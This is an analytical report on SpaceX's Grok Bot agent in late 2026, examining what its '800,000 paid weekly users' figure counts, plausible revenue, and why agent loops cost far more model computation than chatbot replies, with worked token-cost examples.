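# Grok Bot's growth in paying users and the cost of serving them, late 2026

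## What Grok Bot is and how it reached the market

Grok Bot is SpaceX's always-on AI agent. A user describes a job in ordinary language, such as clearing an inbox or filing expenses, and the software does it on a rented computer in a data centre, even when the user is away. SpaceX launched it on 11 August 2026. By early October it had 800,000 paid weekly users by the company's own count, and on 1 November Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that serving it had cost too much relative to revenue. SpaceX has published neither figure, so outsiders have to reason from how the product works, what people pay for it and a few remarks by executives.

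### Tokens, model calls and agents

Grok Bot runs on language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. Images are converted into tokens too. AI companies charge developers by the token, usually at a higher rate for the tokens a model generates (output) than for those it receives (input). For one of SpaceX's coding models, the website Amplifying listed reported mid-2026 rates of $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens.

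In a model call, software sends the model some text, the model processes all of it and generates a reply, and the call ends. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software must resend any earlier text the next call needs. The model runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first built for drawing computer graphics, which suit language models because they do thousands of multiplications at once. Whoever serves the model pays for the GPUs and their electricity, and every token uses a little GPU time and electricity.

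A chatbot typically makes one call to the model per message, or a few if it searches the web, then waits for the user's next message. An agent runs in a loop. The software around the model gives it a goal and a list of possible actions, such as opening a web page, clicking a button or running a command. The model writes out one action. The software performs it, adds the result to a record of the job and calls the model again with the longer record. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the job as done or requests human help. A forty-step job takes about forty calls, though the user may have typed a single sentence. Osmonbekov (2026) concluded in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that frequent users of an agent push up SpaceX's costs without necessarily paying more.

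### The company behind it

xAI, Musk's AI company, introduced the Grok chatbot in November 2023. SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, according to the dated list of announcements from SpaceXSI (2026), which is the same business under a newer name. SpaceX went public in June, which is why its executives now take analysts' questions every quarter. It also bought Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor of the same name.

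SpaceX's AI division appears under several names. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a July report on the release of the division's Grok 4.5 model, called it SpaceXAI. By mid-October, *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) was introducing it to developers as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. Cursor's help pages still use "xAI" in places. SpaceX reports the division's results as a whole, so Grok Bot's share of the revenue cannot be calculated from them. Osmonbekov reported that the division's third-quarter revenue was $7.56 billion, with much of the growth coming from leasing data-centre capacity to other AI companies.

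Besides bringing customers, Cursor runs Grok Bot in its cloud, according to its *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*. On the older plans, Cursor's systems also meter usage and bill for any extra usage.

### What a Bot does

Grok Bot began as an internal prototype and, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), spread across the company before customers could buy it. One account can run several agents, which SpaceX calls Bots, each with its own name, role and memory. The practical limit is roughly 50 Bots per account and six in a group chat, according to xAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026). Some users make one Bot a "chief of staff" that assigns work to the others.

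Users message a Bot from a phone or desktop app, much as they would text a colleague. The app is only for chatting, reviewing and approving. The Bot does its work on a cloud computer, a virtual machine with a browser, files and a terminal, which all the Bots on an account share. A Bot can use a direct software connection to another application if one is available. Otherwise, it clicks and types on the screen as a person would, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot*.

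"Always-on" means that a Bot keeps working after the user closes the laptop and that it can start without a prompt. It starts on its own through what SpaceX calls a routine, a saved set of instructions that runs on a schedule or when an event occurs. xAI's examples include every Monday at nine, every 30 minutes, and whenever someone files a new bug report. So how much work a subscriber's Bots do may have little to do with how often the subscriber opens the app.

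### An invoice job from start to finish

SpaceXAI said that by launch its own staff had given Bots jobs that included processing invoices that arrive in Gmail. The run below is a hypothetical example based on documented features.

An office manager tells a Bot to enter new supplier invoices from the inbox into the accounting software every weekday, and to ask before paying or writing to anyone. On the first run, the Bot reaches a login page. The manager takes control of the Bot's screen, types the password and hands control back. The cloud computer keeps the login for later runs. The Bot then searches the inbox for messages with attachments, opens the first one, and extracts the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date. It switches to the accounting software, opens a blank bill, fills in the fields, saves, and checks the screen to confirm that the entry went through before moving to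 the next invoice. Most of these steps take at least one model call, and if the accounting software has no direct connection, many of the calls include a screenshot.

The fifth invoice does not match the order it refers to. The Bot drafts a query to the supplier but, because of the manager's instruction, puts the draft in the chat as a card instead of sending it. In xAI's design, the card has two buttons, "Send email" and "Discard", and the draft waits until the manager chooses one.

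When a Bot stops for approval depends largely on the user's instructions. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* recommends setting explicit boundaries for several kinds of action, including sending messages, making purchases and transfers, and deleting or overwriting data. Under such instructions, a Bot enters a new bill without asking but needs approval to make a payment or change an existing record. Cursor says an automatic check called Auto Review can also allow an action, require approval for it or deny it. xAI warns that this check misses some side effects, such as what a Bot writes to its own memory.

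xAI's published examples differ considerably in how much a Bot does without the user's approval. *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) describes a sales Bot that leaves every outgoing email for the user to approve, and a customer-support Bot that handles routine refunds by itself within a policy the user has set.

When the invoices are in, the Bot posts a summary. The manager can then have it save the job as a routine, which starts by itself the next day.

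### Plans and prices

People get Grok Bot only as part of a plan that also covers a chatbot, a code editor or extra features on the social network X.

Three plans included Grok Bot at launch. SuperGrok Heavy, the top Grok plan, had drawn complaints about its $300 monthly price in Tom's Guide's *Grok 4 just revealed a $300 a month plan* when it first appeared, and Amplifying still listed it at $300 in mid-2026. Cursor Ultra, the cheapest of the three for an individual, cost $200 a month, and Cursor Teams Premium cost $120 per seat. SpaceX's AI division opened Grok Bot to cheaper plans before the end of August.

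On 12 October the division put its products into one set of plans, described in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). The Grok Bot column comes from Cursor's *Plans and billing*.

| Plan | Monthly price | Grok Bot | Included usage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $0 | No | Limited |
| Plus | $8 | No | Base |
| Premium | $30 | Yes | 4 times Plus |
| Super | $100 | Yes | 15 times Plus |
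| Ultra | $200 | Yes | 50 times Plus |

The $30, $100 and $200 prices were still in place on 2 November, when TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) listed them. On these plans, Grok Bot shares a weekly usage allowance with Cursor and the Grok apps. Ultra costs nearly seven times as much as Premium and includes 12.5 times the usage, so subscribers who use their full allowance pay a little over half as much per unit on Ultra as on Premium.

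Existing subscribers could keep their old plans at their old prices, and many of those plans also include Grok Bot. Cursor Pro, Pro+, Ultra and Teams come with it. Subscribers to SuperGrok, SuperGrok Plus, SuperGrok Heavy or X Premium+ get it by linking their account to Cursor, and people with a seat on the self-serve Grok Business plan get it by signing in with their Grok Business account. SuperGrok Lite does not qualify.

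Cursor treats Cursor Pro, SuperGrok and X Premium+ as the same tier for Grok Bot usage, though their monthly prices differ. Amplifying listed SuperGrok at $30 and X Premium+ at $40, and SpaceXSI put the old combined price of all three at $90, which leaves $20 for Cursor Pro. Someone who holds both a Cursor plan and a linked SuperGrok plan pays for both but gets only the larger of the two allowances. These differences make revenue per Grok Bot user hard to estimate, as does the question of how much of a $30 fee belongs to Grok Bot and how much to the code editor.

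### From launch to early December

- 11 August 2026: SpaceX's AI division launched Grok Bot as a beta on desktop and iOS. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) described the launch as a move from answering prompts toward carrying out work in the systems employees already use.
- 3 September: large companies gained access, after the cheaper individual and team plans.
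- 28 September: the division added Bots that a whole team can share, in SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026).
- 7 October: Musk said that Grok Bot would also use other companies' models, among them Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*.
- 12 October: The X Subscription went on sale.
- 20 October: on SpaceX's third-quarter earnings call, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, gave the figure of 800,000 paid weekly users. Musk called Grok Bot's growth the fastest of any product he had seen, and added that people were using it more each week.
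- 1 November: a user on X asked Musk to reset a weekly allowance that had run out four days early, in a week when many others had complained of tighter limits. Musk answered: "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue." Only 12 days separate this reply from the earnings call.
- Probably 11 November: version 1.0 came out of beta. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) bears the date 2 November, but TMTPost's *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, a Chinese article of 12 November, puts the release in the early hours of that same day, Beijing time. A news site would hardly present a ten-day-old release as that morning's, so the later date looks right. SpaceXSI said that Bots now needed fewer resources to complete a task.
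- Late November: version 1.3.0 brought smaller changes, including handoffs between agents in the messaging app Slack and support for the recruiting tool Ashby, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

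## What "800,000 paid weekly users" counts

In Osmonbekov's account of SpaceX's third-quarter earnings call on 20 October, Gwynne Shotwell told analysts that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, double the number in September. She said businesses were "the fastest-growing category" and were using it for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. Musk described "the fastest growth of a product that I've ever seen in my life". A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026), reports Shotwell's figure as 800,000 paid weekly *active* users, more than double the month before.

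If Shotwell did say "active", the figure must mean people who used Grok Bot that week. Even without that word, it is unlikely to mean everyone whose plan included Grok Bot, because there would be no reason to call that a weekly count and 800,000 would be too few. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus gave about 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers at 31 March, and by October every SuperGrok plan except Lite included Grok Bot. Unless most of those subscribers were on Lite, well over 800,000 people had access.

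### The likely definition

"Paid weekly users" most naturally means people who have paid access to Grok Bot and used it at least once in the week. Press accounts of the call don't define the term, and neither does Cursor's page about plans and billing. SpaceX may formally define it in its quarterly filings, as companies often do with such measures.

A subscriber pays for a plan, even if they never open the product. A monthly active user has used the product at least once in a month and may pay nothing. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) cites SpaceX's prospectus for a count of roughly 117 million monthly active users of Grok AI features at 31 March, up from 89 million three months earlier. The prospectus also gave about 4.4 million X Premium subscribers, or 6.3 million including SuperGrok subscribers, so the great majority of the 117 million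 paid nothing.

A new customer is someone who started paying during the period. The number of new customers matters most for revenue, and a count of paid weekly users is weak evidence of it. If a million people already pay for a plan and the company adds an agent to it, weekly users of the agent can go from zero to several hundred thousand without one new customer.

### Who would be in the count

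The table applies the likely definition to some awkward cases.

| Person | Pays for a plan? | Paid weekly user? | New customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has had Cursor Pro since 2025, tries a Bot once | Yes | Yes, for that week | No |
| Buys SuperGrok in order to use Grok Bot, and uses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a Bot on a seat the company already had | The employer pays | Probably | No |
| Has a seat on the same team, never opens Grok Bot | The employer pays | No | No |
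| Has no plan, uses the free trial | No | Probably not | No |
| Is in the free period of an App Store offer | Not yet | Unclear | Only if the offer turns into a paid plan |

Many of these users are probably long-standing Cursor subscribers. Cursor became part of SpaceX's AI division on 14 August, three days after Grok Bot's launch, and its paying customers came with it, according to SpaceXSI (2026). Trying a Bot cost them nothing extra at the time, because Grok Bot's usage was separate from the Grok and Cursor allowances, according to a later version of the launch page quoted in the blogger Tsai's *Grok Bot* (2026). A subscriber who gave a Bot one errand in the first week of October would count the same as the investor Gavin Baker, who runs 17 Bots according to 东方财富网's *Grok Bot用户连续16天增长！马斯克强调增长速度前所未见* (2026).

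One company's decision to buy Cursor for its programmers, perhaps made long before Grok Bot existed, can produce dozens of paid weekly users. This is because every member of a self-serve Cursor team, one that signs up without a negotiated contract, has access without asking an administrator. Shotwell called businesses the fastest-growing category, which could refer to the number of companies or the number of employees using a Bot. The number of employees can rise quickly while the number of companies hardly changes.

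SpaceX probably left trial users out of a figure it calls "paid". The trial is a fixed usage credit with a seven-day limit, and Cursor says it never becomes a paid plan. According to 凤凰网, Musk has said that Grok Bot has no free tier and that everyone except trial users pays, which suggests SpaceX can tell the two groups apart. It is less clear whether the figure includes people on the App Store offer. Apple runs that offer, and it becomes a paid subscription unless the user cancels, so for a few days the user has a subscription but has paid nothing for it.

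Weekly users are harder to define for Grok Bot than for most chatbots because a Bot can work without its user opening the app. Suppose someone set up a Monday-morning routine in August and has not opened the app since. The Bot still runs every week and uses computing capacity. That person is a weekly user if SpaceX counts accounts on which a Bot did some work, but not if it counts people who open the app. Shared Bots are also ambiguous, since five colleagues who message the same Bot could count as five users or one. They only arrived at the end of September, so they can have had little effect on the early-October number, but they would matter for any later one.

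### From the costliest plans to the cheaper ones

At launch, access for an individual cost at least $200 a month. The free trial existed by 19 August, when it appeared in Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's help pages.

On 21 August xAI added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the rest of the Cursor Teams plans. Cursor Pro was still excluded that day, according to Tech Dev Notes. TMTPost reports that access expanded again on 26 August but does not name the plans. By 28 September, when Tsai quoted the launch page, the list included basic SuperGrok and Cursor Pro, and 26 August is the most likely date they were added. If so, the lowest price for individual access fell from $200 to about $20 a month in roughly two weeks.

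SpaceXAI offered large companies only a waiting list at launch. It opened Grok Bot to them at the start of September, adding access controls, network controls and tools for auditing what Bots do, according to GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026).

### Whether wider access explains the doubling

At an event in London, SpaceX said Grok Bot had about 418,000 weekly users by mid-September, 14% more than the week before, according to a news-agency report in an Emirati newspaper, الإمارات اليوم's *بعد شهر من إطلاقه.. وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف* (2026). The report does not say whether these users were paying, but 800,000 is 1.9 times 418,000, so this may well be the September number Shotwell had in mind. The previous week's count, about 367,000, would fit the "more than double" version.

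If subscribers on the cheaper plans did gain access on 26 August, they had had it for about three weeks when SpaceX counted 418,000 users. Wider access would then largely explain how Grok Bot reached that level so soon after launch. It explains the next 382,000 users less well. At 14% a week, 418,000 users would have grown to about 620,000 three weeks later. To reach 800,000 in that time, growth had to speed up to about 24% a week, even though no further group of individual subscribers seems to have gained access.

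Delayed uptake could explain part of the doubling. Many subscribers do not read product announcements, and people with SuperGrok had to link their account to Cursor before they could start. Large companies usually need some weeks to approve software that logs in to their systems, so those that were given access in early September might well have started using it later that month. Shotwell's remark about businesses fits that. But the 26 August date is an inference. If basic SuperGrok or Cursor Pro was instead added in the second half of September, wider access could account for most of the doubling. The X Subscription played no part because it went on sale after the count.

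SpaceX also had enough existing subscribers to supply the whole 800,000. That number is 42% of the SuperGrok subscribers in the prospectus, which doesn't count Cursor's subscribers because Cursor was not yet part of SpaceX in March. The 4.4 million X Premium subscribers are less relevant, because Tsai's copy of the launch page lists no X plan, and when X Premium+ later qualified, the cheaper X Premium did not. This doesn't prove that existing subscribers made up most of the 800,000, since SpaceX has not said how many were old customers and how many were new. Without that split, the doubling is evidence of little more than fast-rising use.

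### What 800,000 users could be paying

SpaceX has not said how many Grok Bot users are on each plan, so these rough bounds on revenue are only illustrative. Revenue would be $24 million a month if all 800,000 users paid $30 a month, and $160 million if they all paid $200.

Those are the prices of The X Subscription, which came out just after the count. The plans people held in early October ran from about $20 for Cursor Pro to $300 for SuperGrok Heavy, going by the July price in Amplifying. At those prices, the range is $16 million to $240 million. The top figure is far-fetched because it requires every user to be on the most expensive plan, and most of them probably paid much less. Discounts could bring the total below what list prices imply. On-demand usage raises it, and adds a lot to a few people's bills. TMTPost describes an Ultra subscriber with 21 Bots who ran up $325 in a month on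 top of the subscription.

东方财富网 did a similar calculation, using an outside estimate of 600,000 daily users paying $30 a month, and got about $200 million a year. Weekly users are the better basis, because someone who uses a Bot only on Mondays pays the same monthly fee as someone who uses one every day. At $30 a month, 800,000 weekly users would bring in $288 million a year, still a small part of the $48.9 billion forecast for SpaceX's 2026 revenue.

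The larger problem is that much of this money may have been coming in before Grok Bot existed. In a hypothetical case, 600,000 of the 800,000 users already had a plan and kept it, while 200,000 signed up for Grok Bot at $30 a month. Even if all 600,000 were on Cursor Pro at $20, the 800,000 subscriptions would bring in $18 million a month, but Grok Bot would have added only $6 million of that. If 50,000 of the existing subscribers also moved from Cursor Pro to Cursor Ultra at $200 because they wanted more Bot usage, they would add another $9 million a month, more than all the new customers together, without changing the user count.

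It also misses subscribers who would have cancelled without Grok Bot. Their payments are not new revenue, but SpaceX would have lost them. The revenue due to Grok Bot could therefore be anything from close to zero to most of what its users pay. When Musk calls the cost of serving it high "relative to revenue", the meaning depends heavily on which revenue he is counting.

### Musk's "fastest growth"

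Musk's remark is weak as a claim about numbers of people when Grok Bot is compared with Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched on 8 September. Muse had 10 million users by Meta's October earnings call, according to Osmonbekov, and 东方财富网 reports more than 10 million in the United States and Canada alone after about six weeks. Grok Bot took about eight weeks to reach 800,000. The roughly 400,000 people added in Shotwell's doubling would be about 4% of Muse's total.

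The comparison is not quite fair to Grok Bot. Neither account includes how many of Muse's users pay or how many came back after the first try, and it is much harder to find 800,000 people with a paid plan than 800,000 who will try something. Musk may also have meant percentage growth. Doubling in a month is fast by that measure, though high percentages are easier to reach when a product is only a few weeks old. His claim was about what he had personally seen, so little of it can be tested. A more useful comparison would be with the weekly user count of a paid agent of the same age, which Muse's published figures do not provide.

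### After early October

The only later figures are outside estimates of daily users, which 凤凰网 attributes to the web-traffic firm Similarweb and other sources. They rise from under 100,000 in early September to about 155,000 on 20 September and more than 600,000 on 26 October, after 16 straight days of growth. These estimates deserve some caution because the article describes the rise since 20 September as nearly a tripling in less than a month, while its own figures show almost a quadrupling in 36 days. An outside firm also cannot easily tell which users are paying.

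Anyone who uses a Bot on a given day is also a user that week, so the weekly number must be at least as high as the daily one. If the estimate of 600,000 daily users in late October is right, Grok Bot had at least that many weekly users. In September, its 155,000 daily users were about 37% of its 418,000 weekly users. Applying the same ratio to late October gives a guess of about 1.6 million weekly users, twice Shotwell's figure of 800,000. But Musk said on the call that people were using Grok Bot more each week. If they were using it on more days, the ratio would have risen and 1.6 million would be too high.

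SpaceX appears not to have given a newer count by early December. The outside estimates end on 26 October, just before complaints about tighter limits peaked, so they cannot show whether the limits made anyone leave.

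## Why an agent uses more model computation than a chatbot

SpaceX counts each paid weekly user once, however much work their Bot does. The cost of serving that user depends largely on how much text the model reads and writes for them. An agent's model processes far more text than a chatbot's, mostly because it rereads the record of the job at every step.

### One step of the loop

Suppose that in the invoice job, the Bot has a blank bill open and still has to enter the due date. The text the model receives for this step, called its context, includes the Bot's standing instructions, descriptions of the actions available to it, its notes about the user, the manager's request, and the record of every step so far. The model uses all of this to produce one action, such as a click on the date field. The next context contains the same text plus the click and its result, perhaps a screenshot, so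 an email that the Bot opens at the third step is still in the context at the thirtieth.

A chatbot also rereads the conversation each time the user sends a message, so a forty-message chat is structured much like a forty-step job, but the chat only gets longer when the user types. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 of their own working sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. About nine in ten steps in those sessions followed from the result of an earlier action, and only one in ten from a user message.

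### The cost of a job

The price of a job is the sum, over all its steps, of three kinds of token, each multiplied by its own price:

$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( p_{\text{new}} N_k + p_{\text{cached}} C_k + p_{\text{out}} O_k \right)$$

*K* is the number of steps. At step *k*, the model reads *N* new input tokens and *C* cached ones, and generates *O* output tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that output costs the most because the model has to generate it one token at a time. New input is cheaper, and cached input is cheapest.

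For each token it reads, a language model computes a set of numbers that it will need when it generates the reply. Caching works because those numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the server can load the saved numbers and process only the new text at the end. If a word near the beginning has changed, the server can't reuse the saved numbers for anything after it.

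The cached numbers still take up scarce memory, and the model has to read them for each token it generates. Servers also delete them after a while to make room, and then the model has to process the whole context again on the next call.

Caching matters much more to agents than to chatbots. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, tested it on a server that could answer several requests at once. Caching let the server handle 5.6 times as many agent requests on average, but only 3% more single-reply chat requests.

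### A 40-step job

Suppose a job starts with 20,000 tokens of context and each step adds 2,000, including 500 that the model generates. The model reads 20,000 tokens at the first step, 22,000 at the second, and 98,000 at the fortieth, for a total of 2.36 million input tokens. Only 98,000 of these are new, which is the length of the context at the last step. The other 2,262,000 are repeats, and with a perfect cache they are all billed at the lower price for cached tokens.

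These steps are a realistic size. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, a step that lengthened the context added 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average, and the average output was a little over 500 tokens. Forty steps is a long job, although an inbox with a dozen invoices could easily need that many. Nine in ten of the requests in those sessions took about 20 steps or fewer. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that agents working in a web browser, as Bots often do, took 8 to 12 steps per task on one benchmark and 17.4 on average on another.

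SpaceXAI's developer rate card, *Pricing*, listed Grok 4.7 in October at $2 per million new input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The table applies those rates to the job and to an ordinary chatbot reply with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

| | 40-step job, no caching | 40-step job, full caching | Chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $4.72 | $0.20 | $0.004 |
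| Cached input | none | $1.13 | none |
| Output | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.003 |
| Total | $4.84 | $1.45 | $0.007 |

The job costs about 200 times as much as the reply with caching, and nearly 700 times as much without it. Cached tokens make up 78% of the bill even at a quarter of the normal input price, so the cost of an agent's job depends mainly on the cached rate. Grok 4.5 has the same input and output prices as Grok 4.7, but its cached tokens cost $0.30, so the job would cost about $1.00 on the older model. The chatbot reply would cost the same on both.

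Doubling the length of the job more than doubles its cost. Over 80 steps, the model reads 7.92 million tokens and the job costs $4.47, while two separate 40-step jobs cost $2.89 in total. Under the rate card, every price also doubles once a call reaches 200,000 tokens of context, which would happen at this job's 91st step.

These are the prices developers pay, not SpaceX's own costs per token, which it hasn't published. The prices may include a healthy profit, or SpaceX may sell below cost to win customers. The ratio between the job and the reply is more useful than the dollar amounts, but it also depends on how closely the cached price follows the real cost of a cached read. If cached reads cost SpaceX nothing, the job's new input and output alone would still make it 45 times as expensive as the reply.

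It is also unclear which models a Bot uses. In *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user who had started a Bot on a long task reported many calls logged under Claude Opus 5 and a fast version of Grok 4.6. The calls may have come from coding agents the Bot had given work to, but the user said the calls stopped when the Bot did. Fast versions can cost more. SpaceXAI charges twice the standard rates for the fast version of Grok 4.7, which it sells only inside its coding products. SpaceX presumably has to pay for calls to another company's model, so that model's price would be a much better guide to SpaceX's cost than Grok's price is to the cost of running Grok.

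### What makes a job more expensive

Anything that enters the context early is expensive, because the model rereads it at every later step. In the 40-step job, a 1,000-token screenshot taken at the first step costs 0.2 cents to read once and another 1.9 cents to reread. The same screenshot taken just before the last step costs only 0.2 cents. A Bot that clicks through a website collects many screenshots, whereas a direct connection to the application might return a few lines of text. The software can delete old screenshots from the record, but then the saved numbers for everything after the deletion no longer apply.

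Pauses also raise the cost. If the Bot stops for approval before the thirtieth step and the manager replies after the cache has expired, the model must reprocess 76,000 old tokens at full price. That adds 11 cents, the cost of about 16 chatbot replies. Zhu and colleagues found that 97.5% of input came from the cache when a step followed from an earlier action, but only 84.4% when it followed a message from a person, who may have been away for an hour. Across all their sessions, the servers processed 3.8 tokens because of expired or missing caches for every token of new text.

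Whether caching works can depend on the agent's software. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six coding agents on the same models. With one model, Claude Code got only 4% of its input from the cache in one run and 11% in a second, while the other five agents got 83% to 99%. A usage quota cut both Claude Code runs short, but it also cut short two runs of another agent, and those still got more than 90% of their input from the cache.

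Many models also write out reasoning before they choose an action, and developers pay the output price for that reasoning even when the user never sees it. In one part of *Identical Runs, Different Results*, reasoning made up about a third of all generated tokens. SpaceXAI charges a separate fee of half a cent for each web search, which is most of the price of a chatbot reply.

Mistakes add to computation because the failed attempt stays in the record while the agent tries again. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the agent viewed and edited the same files repeatedly much more often in the most expensive runs, which were not reliably more successful. The models also used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved. The difference was about two million tokens per problem for Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, and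 under half a million for GPT-5. A model can save many tokens if it detects early that it can't solve a problem and stops.

Bots that work together make more model calls. Each Bot has its own instructions and memory, so a message from one to another starts at least one more call, in which the recipient's model reads the recipient's context. In an example from xAI, a user asks one Bot to "check in with everyone", and it exchanges six messages with three other Bots. The user then has the Bot repeat the check every morning. If each message causes one call with 20,000 uncached input tokens and 500 output tokens, the six calls cost about 26 cents at Grok 4.7 rates.

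*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured how much energy different set-ups used on software development tasks, which did not include office work. A direct query to the model used the least energy in most cases, and a team of several agents never used the least. However, a single agent was sometimes faster than a direct query at writing code.

### Work that starts without a prompt

In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, coding agents spent 92% of the elapsed time waiting for the user, though sessions left open for days account for much of that. An agent uses no model computation while it waits, so the user's pace limits the cost of serving them.

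Routines remove that limit. A routine that runs every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, including while its owner sleeps. Suppose each run is the simplest possible check, a single call that reads 20,000 tokens, generates 500 and requires no further action. If the cache expires between runs, each check costs 4.3 cents at Grok 4.7 rates, and a day of checks costs $4.13, as much as nearly 600 chatbot replies. The daily total falls to $1.25 if the cache lasts from one run to the next.

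When an event starts a routine, other people may decide how often it runs. The triggers xAI lists include new messages in a chat channel, so a talkative team could set off a Bot hundreds of times a day. Another Bot can also set it to work.

### What Grok Bot's users report

The best public evidence of token use in the product itself is *Grok Bot Ultra users*, another thread on Cursor's forum. A developer on the $200 plan, who had not thought of their use as heavy, had used 65% of the weekly allowance by the end of the first day and 99% by the end of the third. An export for the second and third days alone showed about 284 million Grok Bot tokens, roughly 84% of them cached.

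At standard Grok 4.7 rates, those tokens would cost at least $210, more than the month's subscription. This is only an illustration, since the model isn't named in the thread and SpaceX's own cost may be much lower. The cached share is well below the 95.7% that Zhu and colleagues found for coding agents. At 95.7%, the same number of tokens would cost about $160. Routines and long gaps between messages could explain the difference, since both give the cache time to expire, but one person's export is too little data to confirm this.

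A reply in the thread offered four ways to make the allowance last, and the cost formula accounts for all of them.

The first was to start a fresh conversation for each task, because the model processes the whole history again at every turn. If the 40-step job began in an old chat with 80,000 extra tokens of history, it would cost $3.17, more than twice as much as in a new one. Several people in the thread didn't know they could open a second chat with the same Bot, which is understandable because xAI designed the app around Bots rather than conversations, so users return to the same Bot every day. This design probably encourages the long chats that cost the most.

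Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* says, however, that a Bot keeps preferences, important facts and summaries of its work, so it can stay in its role "without replaying every prior message". That may describe only what a Bot carries from one chat to the next, while the model still rereads the history of the open chat. Summaries can also shorten a single long chat. In about one in ten of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the software replaced most of the record with a summary. This reduces the computation needed for later steps but risks losing a detail that the agent needs.

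The second piece of advice was to run routines less often, hourly or a few times a day. A routine scheduled every five minutes runs 288 times a day. The warning in the reply gave a figure of about 100 for a routine scheduled every few minutes, but that is the rate for one scheduled every 15 minutes.

The reply also suggested passing programming work to Cursor's own cloud agents, which draw on a separate allowance under the older plans. This saves some computation because it keeps the details of the programming out of the Bot's record. But most of the computation only moves from one allowance to another, and SpaceX pays for it either way.

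The last suggestion was to define tasks narrowly and check the usage meter before a big job. Cursor gives similar advice to free-trial users. Their credit is used up by agent steps and tokens, not by the number of messages they send, so a single long job can use up the whole trial.

### What researchers have measured

No outside researcher appears to have measured how much computation Grok Bot uses, but several have measured other agents. Most of them studied programming, where tasks are long and easy to check, so their figures probably overstate the computation a typical office task needs.

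Bai and colleagues ran one agent program with eight leading models on 500 real software problems, four times each, and counted the tokens. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several turns about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. The 40-step job uses about 950 times as many tokens as the chatbot reply, a similar ratio. The difference in cost is smaller than these ratios suggest because most of the agent's tokens are cached, and cached tokens are cheap.

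Token use was also hard to predict. On the same problem with the same model, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Software engineers' estimates of how long a problem would take them only weakly predicted token use. *Identical Runs, Different Results* found a similar spread, with the most expensive of three identical runs costing a median of 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. One agent cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 for the same work. A company that sells agents for a fixed fee therefore can't know in advance what even a fully specified job will cost.

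Zhu and colleagues studied ordinary work by 43 developers, so their data is more realistic than data from test problems. At Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer prices, cached input made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output only 11.2%. The average request cost $1.01 and the median $0.33, because a few very long requests raised the average. The developers were researchers who build computing systems, and they may well use agents more intensively than an office manager would.

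GitHub Copilot's coding agent shows a similar pattern at commercial scale. Its median request had 68,000 tokens of context, about 93% of them cached, and 247 tokens of output, according to figures reproduced in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026). The median chatbot prompt was 750 to 1,050 tokens long.

Energy measures computation more directly than price, which includes the seller's margin. Kim and colleagues measured the electricity that GPUs used to run several agent designs on two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 50 sample questions per benchmark. Their energy comparison covered two designs at their most accurate settings, answering questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. One design reviews its failed attempts and tries again, and the other explores many possible lines of action and picks the best. These designs used 62 to 136 times as much energy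 per question as a single chatbot reply. On the larger model, they used 158 to 348 watt-hours per question, compared with 2.55 for the reply.

Those settings are extreme. Kim and colleagues also tested a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, which is closer to the loop described here. The same server could handle 6.4 chat requests per second, 2.6 requests for the Wikipedia agent, or 1.2 for an agent shopping on a website. The plain agents therefore needed only about 2.5 to 5 times as much server capacity per request as the chatbot. Their contexts were only a few thousand tokens long, and the models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. The absolute energy figures don't carry over to a commercial service either, because they exclude the savings from processing many users' requests together.

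*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The typical values were 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer and 150 watt-hours for a coding-agent task, a ratio of about 440. The agent figure is much less reliable because it is based on analysts' estimates from token counts rather than metered electricity.

In the measurements, an agent uses from less than three times to several hundred times as much model computation as a chatbot. Most of that variation comes from differences in the length of the jobs and their contexts.

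### A short errand against a long research answer

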